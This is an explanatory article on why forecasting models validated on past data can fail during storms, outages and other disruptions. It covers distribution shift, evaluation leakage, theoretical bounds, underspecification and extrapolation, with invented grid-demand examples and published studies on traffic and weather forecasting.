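# Why predictive models validated on past data fail during disruptions, and what scenario testing and drift monitoring can do

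## Predictive models, validation and distribution shift

A predictive model is a rule, usually fitted by a computer to past records, for estimating something unknown from what is known. Grid operators use such models to forecast how much electricity a region will draw tomorrow, airlines use them to forecast delays, and lenders use them to estimate who will repay. Before relying on a model, an organisation normally checks how well the model would have predicted some past period. This check, called validation, works as long as the future resembles that period. Conditions during storms, outages, epidemics and sudden swings in demand are often different, and a bad forecast can be especially harmful then.

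### How engineers train and score a model

In a hypothetical example, a model forecasts a region's electricity demand each morning for every hour of the next day. Its inputs, X, are the weather forecast, the hour, the day of the week, public holidays and demand over the past few days. The outcome, Y, is the demand that the meters record. The region draws about 5,000 megawatts (MW). The model's average error is 2% on ordinary days and 12% on disruption days, which make up 1% of all days, or three to four a year. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic simple.

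To build the model, an engineer collects several years of hourly data on the inputs and the demand. The recorded demand is the label, the true outcome that a prediction is compared with. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions for those hours are close to the labels. A loss function measures how close they are by turning a label y and a prediction ŷ into a penalty. Two common choices are the squared error, (y − ŷ)², and the absolute error, |y − ŷ|. The choice affects how much rare large misses count. Squared error penalizes one miss of 600 MW as much as 36 misses of 100 MW, while absolute error penalizes it as much as six.

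The average of the absolute errors over n predictions is the mean absolute error:

MAE = (|y₁ − ŷ₁| + |y₂ − ŷ₂| + … + |yₙ − ŷₙ|) / n

The 2% and 12% above are average errors, with each error divided by the actual demand before averaging. At a demand of 5,000 MW, they come to 100 MW and 600 MW.

A flexible model can fit its training records very closely, including their random variation, so its errors on those records understate its errors on new ones. The textbook section *Evaluating forecast accuracy* therefore accepts only held-out data, meaning data not used to fit the model, as evidence of accuracy. When the records are in time order, the usual test is a backtest, in which the model predicts each past period from earlier data only. The engineer trains the model on everything up to 31 March, forecasts 1 April, adds the true figures for 1 April, forecasts 2 April, and continues to the end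 of the year. A fair backtest also uses the weather forecast that was available at the time, because using the weather that actually followed would overstate the model's accuracy.

Many models also give a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability. One simple way to build a 90% interval is to find the size that 90% of held-out errors do not exceed. If that size is 200 MW, a forecast of 5,000 MW has an interval from 4,800 to 5,200 MW. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals. Because the width comes from past errors, most outcomes will fall outside their intervals in a week when forecasts miss by about 600 MW.

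Scoring a live model requires labels, the true outcomes of the events it predicted. The wait between a prediction and its label, called the label delay, is perhaps a day for metered demand and years for loan repayment.

### The assumption behind validation

The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. For the demand model it covers both how common freezing mornings are and how much power the region draws on them. A validation score estimates the expected loss

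E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

where f is the model, ℓ is the loss, and the average runs over the joint distribution that produced the held-out data. The organisation cares about the same average over the joint distribution that will produce next year's data. If the two distributions are the same, the score is a fair estimate of future error. A larger held-out set from the same past reduces the sampling noise in the score, but it cannot repair a difference between the distributions.

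*Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) observes that textbook methods assume a model will be used in the same conditions in which it was developed. Forecasters had already met this problem in practice. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) advised testing a method, ideally, in the situations where people will use it. That advice is hard to follow when the situation is a storm that comes once a decade, and current practice still falls short of it. *Time Series Forecasting Benchmarks Need Scenario-Grounded Stress Testing* (Zhao, Xu and Xue, 2026) argues that standard benchmarks rarely check whether the errors they measure carry over to deployment.

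A distribution shift is any difference between the joint distribution in training and the one in use. A shift is harmful if it raises the model's error above a tolerance the operator has stated, such as 4% for the demand model.

### Covariate shift, label shift and concept drift

Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution into factors:

P(X,Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y)

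Here P(X) is the frequency of the inputs, and P(Y|X) is the distribution of outcomes for given inputs, the relation a forecasting model is trained to estimate. P(Y), the frequency of the outcomes, and P(X|Y), the distribution of inputs for given outcomes, describe the same data. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025), a study of models that track what students know, classifies shifts by which factor changes, and most current work takes a similar approach.

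Under covariate shift, the distribution of the inputs (covariates), P(X), changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a hard winter brings thirty freezing mornings where the training years had ten each, but homes and firms use as much power at any given temperature as before. Such a shift does not necessarily make a model less accurate. In the opening chapter of the 2009 volume, Amos Storkey gives the case of a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke, but not the risk for a person with given habits, so a model that has learned this relation correctly needs no correction.

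Models are often too simple to fit the true relation across all inputs. If demand follows a curve as the temperature falls and the model is a straight line, the line that best fits mild days will predict poorly in a cold winter. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) proposes weighting each past observation by the ratio of the new input density to the old one, so that the few cold days in the records count for more in the fit. Shimodaira showed that, with large samples, these weights are the best choice when the model's form is wrong, and equal weights are best when it is right.

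Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Suppose a utility uses a classifier to flag transformers that are about to fail. A warning pattern in the sensor readings appears in 80% of failing transformers and 4% of healthy ones, and normally 1% of transformers are failing (these figures are also invented). By Bayes' rule, the chance that a transformer with the pattern is failing is 0.008 / (0.008 + 0.0396), or about 17%. After a long heat wave, 5% are failing. The pattern is still as common as before within each group, but the chance that a transformer with it is failing rises to 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.038), or about 51%. A classifier that still reports 17% badly understates the risk. If the utility knows the new failure rate, it can easily correct the estimate by replacing P(Y) in the formula. The correction is much harder if the utility has to infer that rate from the readings.

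The transformer example also shows that the categories overlap, because the change in P(Y) has altered P(Y|X). Concept drift is any change in P(Y|X), whether sudden or slow. At −5 °C, the region might draw 5,600 MW on a normal working day but 5,000 MW when schools and offices are shut. If the model's inputs do not include the closures, they will be the same for both days. A model trained on absolute error will then forecast close to 5,600 MW for both, because nearly all the cold days in its training data were working days. Its forecast for the second day will be about 600 MW too high, an error of about 12%.

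Whether a change counts as concept drift therefore depends partly on the choice of inputs. If the engineer had included a variable for closures, and the records had contained enough closed days, the same event would have been a covariate shift, meaning an unusual input with a familiar relation to demand. Storkey notes more generally that a model can omit a cause of the outcome and still predict well for years, as long as that cause keeps behaving as it did. When the cause changes, the relation the model learned between inputs and outcome changes too.

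### Where the terms come from, and how usage differs

The terminology came from several research communities and is still not fully standardized. Shimodaira, a statistician, was thinking of sample surveys and designed experiments, where the people or settings observed differ from the population of interest. The 2009 volume grew out of a 2006 workshop at a machine-learning conference and uses "dataset shift" to mean "distribution shift" as defined above. "Concept drift" is an older term that became standard through research on data streams, where records arrive continuously and the model has to keep up. The usual reference is *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation* by Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), which appeared in print in a journal in 2014.

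Gama and colleagues define concept drift as any change in the joint distribution of inputs X and target Y between two points in time. They separate "real" drift, a change in P(Y|X), from "virtual" drift, a change in P(X) alone. Later authors often use "concept drift" only for the real kind, as *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift* (2025) does in a footnote. Incoming inputs show a change in P(X) but can look normal when P(Y|X) changes, so an operator told that a system "detects drift" needs to know which kind is meant.

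Shifts caused by faulty or altered instruments are hard to classify. *Model-Agnostic Online Certificate-Driven Calibration for Time Series Forecasting Under Distribution Shift* (2026) lists sensor replacement and recalibration under covariate shift, since the process that generates the outcome has not changed. But if a model predicts demand from temperature and a new thermometer reads two degrees too high, the relation between recorded temperature and demand has changed, even though the relation between actual temperature and demand has not, and the model uses the recorded temperature. Storkey puts such changes in measurement in a separate category, "domain shift", which seems safer.

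### Disruption regimes

A disruption regime is a period in which an unusual event, such as a storm, an outage or a lockdown, changes how data are generated or recorded. It may last hours or months, and the operator seldom knows when it will end.

Seasonality differs from disruption because it repeats. Demand in January is very different from demand in July, but every training year contains both months and the model's inputs include the calendar. Slow drift does produce data unlike the training data, as when rooftop solar panels spread and midday demand on the grid falls a little each year, but it is gradual enough for regular retraining to keep up. An outlier is a one-off deviation, such as when a meter transmits 50,000 instead of 5,000 and the next reading is normal. Gama and colleagues don't count outliers as drift and see no need to adapt a model to them. In a disruption regime, the errors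 persist and tend to be in the same direction because they share a cause. In the first hour, though, nobody may be able to tell the start of a disruption from a bad reading.

Zhao and colleagues instead distinguish a "local event", a disturbance with an onset and an end, from a "regime change", a persistent shift in how the data arise. A three-day ice storm and a lockdown that permanently alters working habits are both disruption regimes, but in their scheme the storm would be a local event and the lockdown would be closer to a regime change.

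One of Storkey's models, which he calls mixture component shift, gives the idea a mathematical form. The data come from two sources, ordinary days and disruption days, in proportions 1 − π and π:

P(X,Y) = (1 − π) · P_ordinary(X,Y) + π · P_disruption(X,Y)

In the demand model's training data, π is 0.01, so the second term barely affects an average over the year. During a storm, π is effectively 1. The mixture model assumes that each source stays the same and only their proportions change, so it also assumes that the next disruption will resemble earlier ones. For a kind of event the region has never had, P_disruption is unknown.

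A single storm can change nearly everything in these formulas because it affects many variables at once. Suppose an overnight ice storm brings temperatures that are rare in the records, which changes P(X). Schools and offices close, so the same temperature now goes with a different demand, which changes P(Y|X). By noon, falling branches have cut power lines to thousands of homes. The meters there record zero even though residents still want to heat their houses, so the label no longer measures what it did the day before. Ice also disables a weather station. Storkey notes that sensors may well be more likely to fail in the conditions that produce extreme readings, so that the records under-represent those conditions. Because recent demand is one of the model's inputs, the falsely low readings from the outage also enter the next morning's forecast.

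Researchers have long recognized that different types of drift can occur together. Gama and colleagues allow for all of them at once, and *Drift Happens* (2026), a study of how neural networks handle change over time, treats isolated shifts as rare. Zhao and colleagues describe the Texas winter storm of February 2021 as a combination of record heating demand, frozen power plants and correlated sensor outages.

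The standard corrections fail when these shifts are combined, because each assumes that one factor stays fixed while it adjusts another. Shimodaira's weights are correct only if P(Y|X) has not changed, and the Bayes correction for label shift is correct only if P(X|Y) has not changed. The ice storm changes both within its first day.

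## What a score on past data can and cannot show

Organisations usually choose a model before a disruption, by comparing average errors over a past period. These averages mostly measure performance on ordinary days.

### How an average hides rare errors

If a share p of all days are disruption days, a model's average error is

average error = (1 − p) · ordinary error + p · disruption error

The demand model from the running example (model A) has errors of 2% and 12%, and p is 0.01. A competing model, model B, has errors of 1.9% and 20%.

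Model A: 0.99 · 2% + 0.01 · 12% = 2.10%

Model B: 0.99 · 1.9% + 0.01 · 20% = 2.08%

An organisation that chooses by average score will pick model B. At a demand of 5,000 MW, its forecasts will then be 5 MW more accurate on an ordinary day and 400 MW less accurate on a disruption day.

The plain average gives a percentage point of error the same weight on every day. But during a storm, the spare power plants may already be running, so an error of the same size can lead to blackouts. If error on disruption days does ten times as much harm, model A is the better choice, with a weighted total of 1.98 + 1.20 = 3.18 against 1.88 + 2.00 = 3.88 for model B. The choice reverses once error on disruption days does about 1.24 times as much harm as error on other days.

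Even without weighting, the result depends on how many disruption days the test year happened to include. Model B has the lower average error if there were four, and model A does if there were five. An organisation can avoid this by reporting the errors for ordinary days and disruption days separately, but the figure for disruption days will rest on very little data.

### How little a validation year contains

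A year of hourly forecasts yields 8,760 errors, about 88 of them on disruption days if those make up 1% of the year. Disruption days come in groups, because a storm or an outage lasts for several days. If these episodes arrive at random at an average rate of r per year, the chance of a year without any is e⁻ʳ, which is about 37% for one episode a year and about 90% for one every ten years. If each day instead had an independent 1% chance of disruption, the chance of a year without any would be 0.99³⁶⁵, or about 2.6%. In a year without an episode, model A scores 2.0% and model B 1.9%, and these scores don't show how the two would differ in a storm.

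When an episode does occur, its 88 hourly errors carry much less information than 88 independent observations, because they share a cause. If every pair of n errors has correlation ρ, their average is about as informative as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent errors. For 88 errors and a correlation of 0.5, that is about two independent errors.

Even a long record without failures can be consistent with a high failure rate. Suppose a model's error stayed below the tolerance in each of ten past episodes. If its true failure rate per episode is q, the chance of such a record is (1 − q)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 26%. At 95% confidence, then, the model could still fail in roughly one episode out of four. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 59 episodes without a failure. At one episode a year, that is 59 years, during which the grid and its customers would change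 greatly. The calculation also assumes that the episodes are independent and alike, so it understates the risk if the next one is of a new kind.

### Leakage between training and test data

Even these few episodes can give a misleading score if the engineer divides the data carelessly. Leakage occurs when a model is trained on information that would not be available when it makes a real prediction. A common cause is a random split. Suppose the engineer shuffles all the hourly records, trains on 80% of them and tests on the rest. Of the 72 hours of a three-day ice storm, about 58 go into training and 14 into the test set. For a test hour at 14:00, there is a 96% chance that the training data include at least one of the 13:00 and 15:00 records from that day. A flexible model can estimate the missing hour from these neighbours, so its test score measures how well it fills gaps in a known storm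 rather than how well it would predict a future one.

A rolling backtest prevents this, because every prediction uses only earlier data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, 2025) describes rolling windows as the method that forecasters widely regard as best practice. The engineer can refit the model at each step, or fit it once and only move the test window forward, which takes less computation. A model refitted each night will have data from the first day of a storm when it forecasts the second. That is fair only if the operator would have had those data, including the labels, by then. In a backtest of a lending model, the engineer has to withhold many outcomes that are now on file, because labels take years to arrive.

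A ten-year backtest in a region with one storm a year contains about ten storms, and rolling the window forward does not add more. The earliest storms also test a model trained on very little data. Leaving a whole past disruption out of training and testing on that alone (an event hold-out) does not increase the number of events either. If the team tries fifty versions of the model on the same backtest and keeps the best, that version may have scored highest partly because it happened to fit those particular storms.

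### What theory guarantees after a shift

Learning theory offers a way to connect error on past data with error under new conditions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how badly a classifier can do when the data change. Their result covers yes-or-no predictions, so suppose that a classifier flags days on which demand will exceed 5,500 MW. Ordinary days are the source, S, and disruption days are the target, T. For any classifier h in a given class,

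ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S,T) + λ

The left side is the classifier's error rate during the disruption. The source error, ε_S(h), is its error rate on ordinary days, which we can estimate from held-out data.

The divergence, d(S,T), measures how much the inputs have changed in ways that matter to this class of classifiers. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some share of ordinary days and some share of disruption days. The divergence is twice the largest difference between those two shares for any pair in the class.

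The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of the error on ordinary days and the error on disruption days that any single classifier in the class could achieve. The classifier that achieves it is h\*.

The proof compares h with h\*. During the disruption, h can be wrong only where h\* is wrong or where the two disagree. On ordinary days they disagree only when at least one of them is wrong, which happens at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h\*) of the time. During the disruption, the rate of disagreement can be higher by at most ½ d(S,T). Adding the error of h\* during the disruption gives the bound, since λ is the sum of h\*'s errors on ordinary days and during the disruption.

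An invented example shows how loose the bound can be. Suppose each classifier in the class flags a day when the temperature is below some cutoff. Cutoffs of −2 °C and −8 °C give different answers only for days between those temperatures, which make up 4% of ordinary days and 90% of days in a cold spell. Half the divergence is therefore at least 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.86. With a source error of 3%, the bound allows an error rate of 89% or more, even if λ is zero. The classifier might still be wrong only 3% of the time, because the bound only limits the worst case.

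For an event that has not happened, an operator cannot calculate the bound at all. Estimating the divergence takes no outcomes, and Ben-David and colleagues show that one can approximate it by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. But it does take inputs from the disruption. Once a storm has begun there are some, though far too few. With m unlabelled inputs from each side, the estimate needs an added allowance for sampling error of

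4 √((2v · log(2m) + log(2/δ)) / m)

where v, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the class is and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. For the temperature cutoffs v is 1. With 72 hours of storm data and δ at 5%, the allowance comes to about 1.7, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Pushing it below 0.05 would take nearly 190,000 independent inputs from each side.

The term λ is even harder to estimate, because it depends on outcomes during the disruption. If concept drift changes the outcomes for inputs that are common in both periods, every classifier in the class will often be wrong in one period or the other, and λ will be large. Ben-David and colleagues point out that there is then no hope of finding a good classifier for the target by training on the source alone. The bound is useful mainly as a list of the conditions under which a past score carries over to the disruption.

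### Models that past data cannot tell apart

Two models can have the same score on held-out data and still behave very differently in a disruption. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it could return many different models with about the same held-out error. The procedure returns one of them more or less arbitrarily.

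D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is a standard epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D for which a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, and early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference. A β of 0.3 with a D of 10 gives growth of 0.2 a day, and so does a β of 1.2 with a D of 1, so both fit the first weeks equally well. But by the standard equations, infections peak at about 30% of the population in the first case and about 1.5% in the second. They generated their data from the epidemic model itself, so the model's form was correct, but the predicted peaks still differed by orders of magnitude depending on the value of D at which they started the fitting.

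In one study, researchers used the UK Biobank, a large collection of health and genetic records, to build 1,000 models that predict eye pressure from genes. Many genetic variants nearly always occur together, so each model used a different representative of each group of variants. All the models did about equally well on British people whose data was not used in training, but their accuracy on people with other backgrounds varied widely. The rank correlation between accuracy in the two groups was 0.135, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The usual rule for picking representatives did slightly better than random choice on the British people and no better on people with other backgrounds.

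D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from cases in which a model scores better on past data by learning a misleading pattern. In those cases, models trained in the same way should all share the same defect. With underspecification they differ, sometimes only because of the random seed, the number that sets a model's starting values. They found such differences in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and predictions from health records. A utility could check for them by training its demand model twenty times with different seeds and comparing the forecasts for a simulated ice storm. A wide spread would mean that the utility's records do not determine how the model behaves in such a storm.

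### Whether better past scores carry over

Other researchers have found a much closer link between past and shifted performance. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, evaluated more than 3,000 models, mostly image classifiers, on data like their training data and on shifted data. After they rescaled both accuracies to stretch the ends of the range, the models fell close to a straight line in most of their comparisons. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for:

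| Models | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| 219 classifiers of everyday photographs | a new test set collected in the same way | 0.996 |
| 162 classifiers of satellite images from 2002–2013 | images from 2016–2018 | 0.984 |
| 66 pretrained classifiers of wildlife photographs | cameras in new locations | 0.881 |
| 63 wildlife classifiers trained from scratch | cameras in new locations | 0.536 |

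When this pattern, called accuracy on the line, holds, the model with the better past score usually also does better after the shift, though accuracy can still drop a great deal. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) points out that fitting the line requires labelled data from the shifted conditions. So before a storm, the pattern can at best suggest which model will do better, not how large its errors will be.

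Miller and colleagues also reported a clear exception. Tumour classifiers that were 95% accurate on tissue images from the hospitals in the training data ranged from about 50% accurate, no better than guessing, to 95% accurate on images from a new hospital.

These results conflict less with those of D'Amour and colleagues than they seem to. Miller and colleagues compared models of widely varying quality, including some trained on as little as 1% of the data, while D'Amour and colleagues compared models with nearly equal scores. A correlation can be strong over the whole range and still be of little help to an organisation choosing between models that score 2.10% and 2.08%.

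Much of this evidence comes from images. Two benchmarks test models under shift on data closer to a forecaster's. Wild-Time (2022) splits its data by date, and TableShift (2023) uses tables such as health and financial records. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) returned to the tumour images and found models that were less accurate at the familiar hospitals but more accurate at the new one. Many of these models came from a training method that deliberately produces varied models, so a comparison of conventionally trained models could easily have missed them. It also found inverse patterns, to different extents, in four of five further datasets.

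Researchers have since begun to explain when higher accuracy on familiar data stops predicting higher accuracy on shifted data. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 models on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the correct label. When they also corrupted labels at random and trained the models until they fitted every label, including the wrong ones, models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. The relation was positive with clean labels, and positive but weaker when training on corrupted labels stopped before the models had memorized the errors. They argue that a model can fit wrong labels only by relying on irrelevant details of the inputs, which a shift then changes. In a simpler simulation with noisy labels, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data and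 lowered it on shifted data.

The benchmarks may also have made the linear relationship between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data look more general than it is. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) identified the shifts that expose a model's reliance on a misleading pattern and showed that the relationship disappears under them. Most of the leading datasets they examined still showed the relationship, which suggests that these datasets lack such shifts. They recommend that future benchmarks use data from natural interventions, meaning disruptions such as a pandemic.

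A linear relationship between past scores and scores on shifted data can also hold on average but fail for a large part of that data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched the shifted data in common benchmarks for subsets where models with better past scores did worse. They excluded examples that were simply hard to classify. Some of the subsets contained more than half of the shifted data. MIT EECS's account of the work, *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, gives the example of chest X-ray models. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst for up to 75% of patients at another, although their average there was high. Because the researchers were looking for failures, their results show that such subsets exist but not how often an operator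 would encounter one by chance.

A score on past data can help in choosing between models even in difficult cases. The *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested ways of correcting image models that rely on misleading clues. On one medical dataset, models with similar validation scores differed noticeably on the test set, but the model with the best validation score still did best. This held only when the validation data were correctly labelled for the misleading clue. When an automatic method supplied those labels, choosing by validation score was about as good as choosing at random. For mild shifts, the past score is a reasonable guide to which model is better. The case for relying on it during a storm or an outage is much weaker, because none of these studies followed forecasting models through one.

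### Forecasts scored by regime

Road traffic is a closer parallel because it switches between regimes every day. In *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested three time-series foundation models, which are forecasters pretrained on many series and applied to new ones without further training. They used speeds recorded every five minutes on freeways in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area, and sorted each test period into free flow (always above 55 mph), congestion (always below 25 mph) or transition (everything else).

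For forecasts up to an hour ahead in the Bay Area, the mean absolute error was about 3 mph overall and 11 mph in transitions. In Los Angeles it was about 6 mph overall and 10 mph in transitions. Free-flowing traffic made up most of the data and kept the averages low. The models' 90% prediction intervals contained the true speed near 90% of the time in free flow, but in Bay Area transitions one model's intervals contained it only 55% of the time.

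At 6:45 on a weekday morning, traffic moving at 55 mph will either keep flowing or slow to about 15 mph. The intervals failed because the models centred them between those outcomes, at around 30 to 45 mph, where speeds rarely stay for long. A standard method that widens intervals after each miss raised coverage in the Bay Area transitions by only about one percentage point. Mixing in outcomes that had followed similar speeds at the same sensor raised the worst model's coverage from 55% to 71%, but made the intervals much wider.

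The size of these gaps should be interpreted cautiously, because Wang and colleagues used only sensors on congestion-prone stretches of road and assigned each regime from the speeds that followed. Even an ideal forecaster would do worse on periods selected because the speed turned out to change. But this selection cannot fully explain the gaps, because a simple lookup of past speeds at each sensor reached 82% coverage in the same transitions. Rush hour happens every working day, so if an average can hide errors of this size there, it can also hide them in a less familiar disruption such as an ice storm.

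### Test data already used in training

Time-series foundation models are also prone to a form of leakage that a rolling backtest cannot prevent. Their developers train them on huge collections of public data, which may include the series that others later use to test them. Meyer and colleagues traced the data behind 22 published models and identified 401 datasets, of which only 6% had never been used to train or fine-tune any model. Some models were trained on a dataset of Australian electricity demand that was used as supposedly unseen test data for others.

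Such overlaps are hard to find. Meyer and colleagues describe one dataset that is a subset of the Australian data divided by 1,000, and another that circulates under three names. *It's TIME* (2026) notes that contamination is harder to spot in time series than in text, because a column of numbers has no meaning for a reader to recognize. *TSFMAudit* (2026) tries to detect contamination from how a model adapts during a short probe, and reports tests on six models and 187 datasets.

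Removing every copy of the test series would not be enough, since other series from the same period can contain the same information. Meyer and colleagues report an experiment in which a model trained without any metro data forecast metro ridership in Madrid. Its mean absolute error was 439 when the training data for buses, roads and trains stopped before the test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when those data ran through the test period.

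To see whether this also happens in a disruption, Meyer and colleagues trained a small model on 484 series, including seven stock indices, and had it forecast a withheld eighth index, the S&P 500, through 2020. One version had stock data only up to December 2019. The other had data up to December 2020, which included the pandemic crash in other markets. Up to the start of May, the version with the later data had an average error of about 190 points, compared with 217 for the other, and it did better in eight of ten runs. For the rest of the period the two were practically equal, so the leak helped only during the disruption, when an accurate score would matter most. This was a small model and a single event, and Meyer and colleagues say the size of the effect in full-scale foundation models is still largely unknown.

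One proposed rule is to test only on data from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) recommends the same and describes a benchmark that its developers can keep updating automatically. The rule addresses both kinds of leakage, but it also excludes the best-documented disruptions, such as the 2020 lockdowns and the 2021 Texas winter storm, because they happened well before any new model's training cutoff. The operator has to wait for another disruption, and in a region that averages one a year, there is about a 61% chance that none will occur in the first six months after the cutoff.

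## When inputs go beyond anything in the training data

Even a backtest without leakage covers only conditions that have already occurred. A severe cold spell can bring temperatures lower than any in the records, and the forecast then depends on how the model extrapolates. Even if this is a pure covariate shift, Shimodaira's weights cannot correct for it, because the records contain no days that cold.

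### How each kind of model extrapolates

Suppose a country's electricity demand is 40 gigawatts (GW) at 10 °C and rises by 1 GW for every degree of cold. The coldest day in the training data was −5 °C, when demand was 55 GW. The weather forecast for tomorrow is −15 °C. (These numbers are invented.)

A decision tree sorts days by yes-or-no tests, such as whether the temperature is below −4 °C. Each path ends in a leaf, and the forecast is the average demand of the training days in that leaf. Every day colder than the last cutoff lands in the same leaf, so the forecast for −15 °C is the same as for −5 °C. Both forecasts are 55 GW, or slightly less if the leaf also contains some milder days. Random forests and gradient boosting, two widely used methods, average or add up the forecasts of many trees. Each tree's forecast stops changing beyond its last cutoff, so the combined forecast does too.

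Many neural networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for a negative input and leave a positive input unchanged, so the graph of one unit is two straight lines joined at a bend. A network combines many of these units, and past the last bend its output is a straight line. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed that simple ReLU networks quickly become linear along any direction from the origin, the point where all inputs are zero, and therefore fail to extrapolate most curved relations. In the example, a network that has learned a slope of 1 GW per degree forecasts 65 GW. But the slope at the edge of the data depends on the few coldest days in the records. If training had produced a slope of 0.8 there, the forecast would be 63 GW, and the held-out error on ordinary days would hardly differ.

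Other models forecast mainly from recent demand. The simplest repeats yesterday's figure. If demand was 55 GW yesterday at −5 °C, it forecasts 55 GW for the first day at −15 °C. Its forecast catches up on the second day, but is far too high for the day the cold ends.

If demand keeps rising at the same rate, it will reach 65 GW, and the network will be right and the tree 10 GW too low. But if many homes have heat pumps that switch to a less efficient kind of electric heating below −5 °C, demand could rise by 2 GW for each further degree of cooling and reach 75 GW. The network would then be 10 GW too low and the tree 20 GW too low. If every heater is already running at full power at −5 °C, demand will stay near 55 GW and the tree will be right. The training data are the same in all three cases, so the engineer could not have used validation scores to choose between the models, but someone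 who knows how the country heats its homes could have said which to use.

### New combinations of familiar inputs

An operator can catch a temperature of −15 °C by checking each input against its past range. That check misses days when every input is within its range but the combination is new. Suppose the training data contain calm days at −4 °C and stormy days at 8 °C, but no stormy days at −4 °C. Wind makes houses lose heat faster, and the effect may be much larger in the cold. A tree will put a stormy day at −4 °C in a leaf with either the calm cold days or the mild stormy ones, depending on which variable it split first. A ReLU network will extend the slopes it learned from the two groups.

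*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) uses August temperatures and wind speeds at one location to illustrate the difference between checking each variable's range and checking the combination of values. The two ranges form a rectangle. The convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the training points, leaves out the rectangle's corners. A new point in one of those corners is within both ranges, although nothing like it is in the training data.

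When a model has many inputs, its training data leave most of the input space empty. Dividing ten inputs into ten bands each gives ten billion combinations, while ten years of hourly data contain only 87,600 records. Zhang and colleagues cite an argument that new points in high-dimensional data very probably lie outside the convex hull of the training data. Models often do well there, so being outside the hull is not by itself a reason to distrust a forecast.

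An unusual pattern can cause a forecast to fail even when no single quantity is extreme, as happens with some cyclone tracks. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) tested Pangu-Weather, an AI weather model, on storms from 2020 to 2024. Pangu-Weather forecast tracks better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

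### Removing the strongest cyclones from training

Weather forecasting provides the best controlled evidence on extrapolation, partly because AI models can be compared with physics-based ones. Physics-based models calculate the atmosphere's future state from equations of motion, which apply whether or not the weather breaks a historical record. AI models learn from past states how the atmosphere tends to develop. Most train on ERA5, a reconstruction of past global weather from observations.

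Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran what amounts to an event hold-out for a whole class of storms. They artificially created gray swans, events that are physically possible but so rare that the training data contain no example. To do this, they trained separate versions of the AI model FourCastNet on ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015. One version had all the data, while others had no tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, either worldwide or in just one ocean basin (the North Atlantic or the western Pacific). They then tested the models on Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The gap between training and test was large, since on the usual scale Category 3 begins at sustained winds of 111 mph and Category 5 at 157 mph.

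After training without the stronger storms, the model could not accurately forecast the Category 5 cyclones. The usual average score did not reveal this failure, because all versions of the model were about equally accurate on global weather. The model did show promise in learning from strong storms in one region and forecasting them in another. It apparently needed some examples of such storms in its training data, though not necessarily from the same ocean.

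*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* examines Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024, which the AI model GraphCast predicted well. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that models can generalize to a new local event if it resembles past extremes elsewhere. A utility might try the same approach by adding data from a colder region to its training set. This would help only if homes in both regions respond similarly to cold, and differences in insulation or heating could easily make the borrowed data misleading.

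The experiment used a single AI model, and later models forecast cyclones much better when trained on enough examples. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, which trains on a cyclone database as well as atmospheric data. The model forecasts storm intensity better than HAFS, a specialized regional model. This shows that AI models can learn to forecast intense storms, but not that they can do so without such storms in their training data.

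### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

Zhang and colleagues studied the same question using naturally occurring weather records. For every point on a global land grid (excluding Antarctica) and every calendar month, they found the highest temperature, lowest temperature and highest wind speed in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017. They then collected every case in 2018 and 2020 that exceeded these limits. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can produce thousands of records at neighbouring points.

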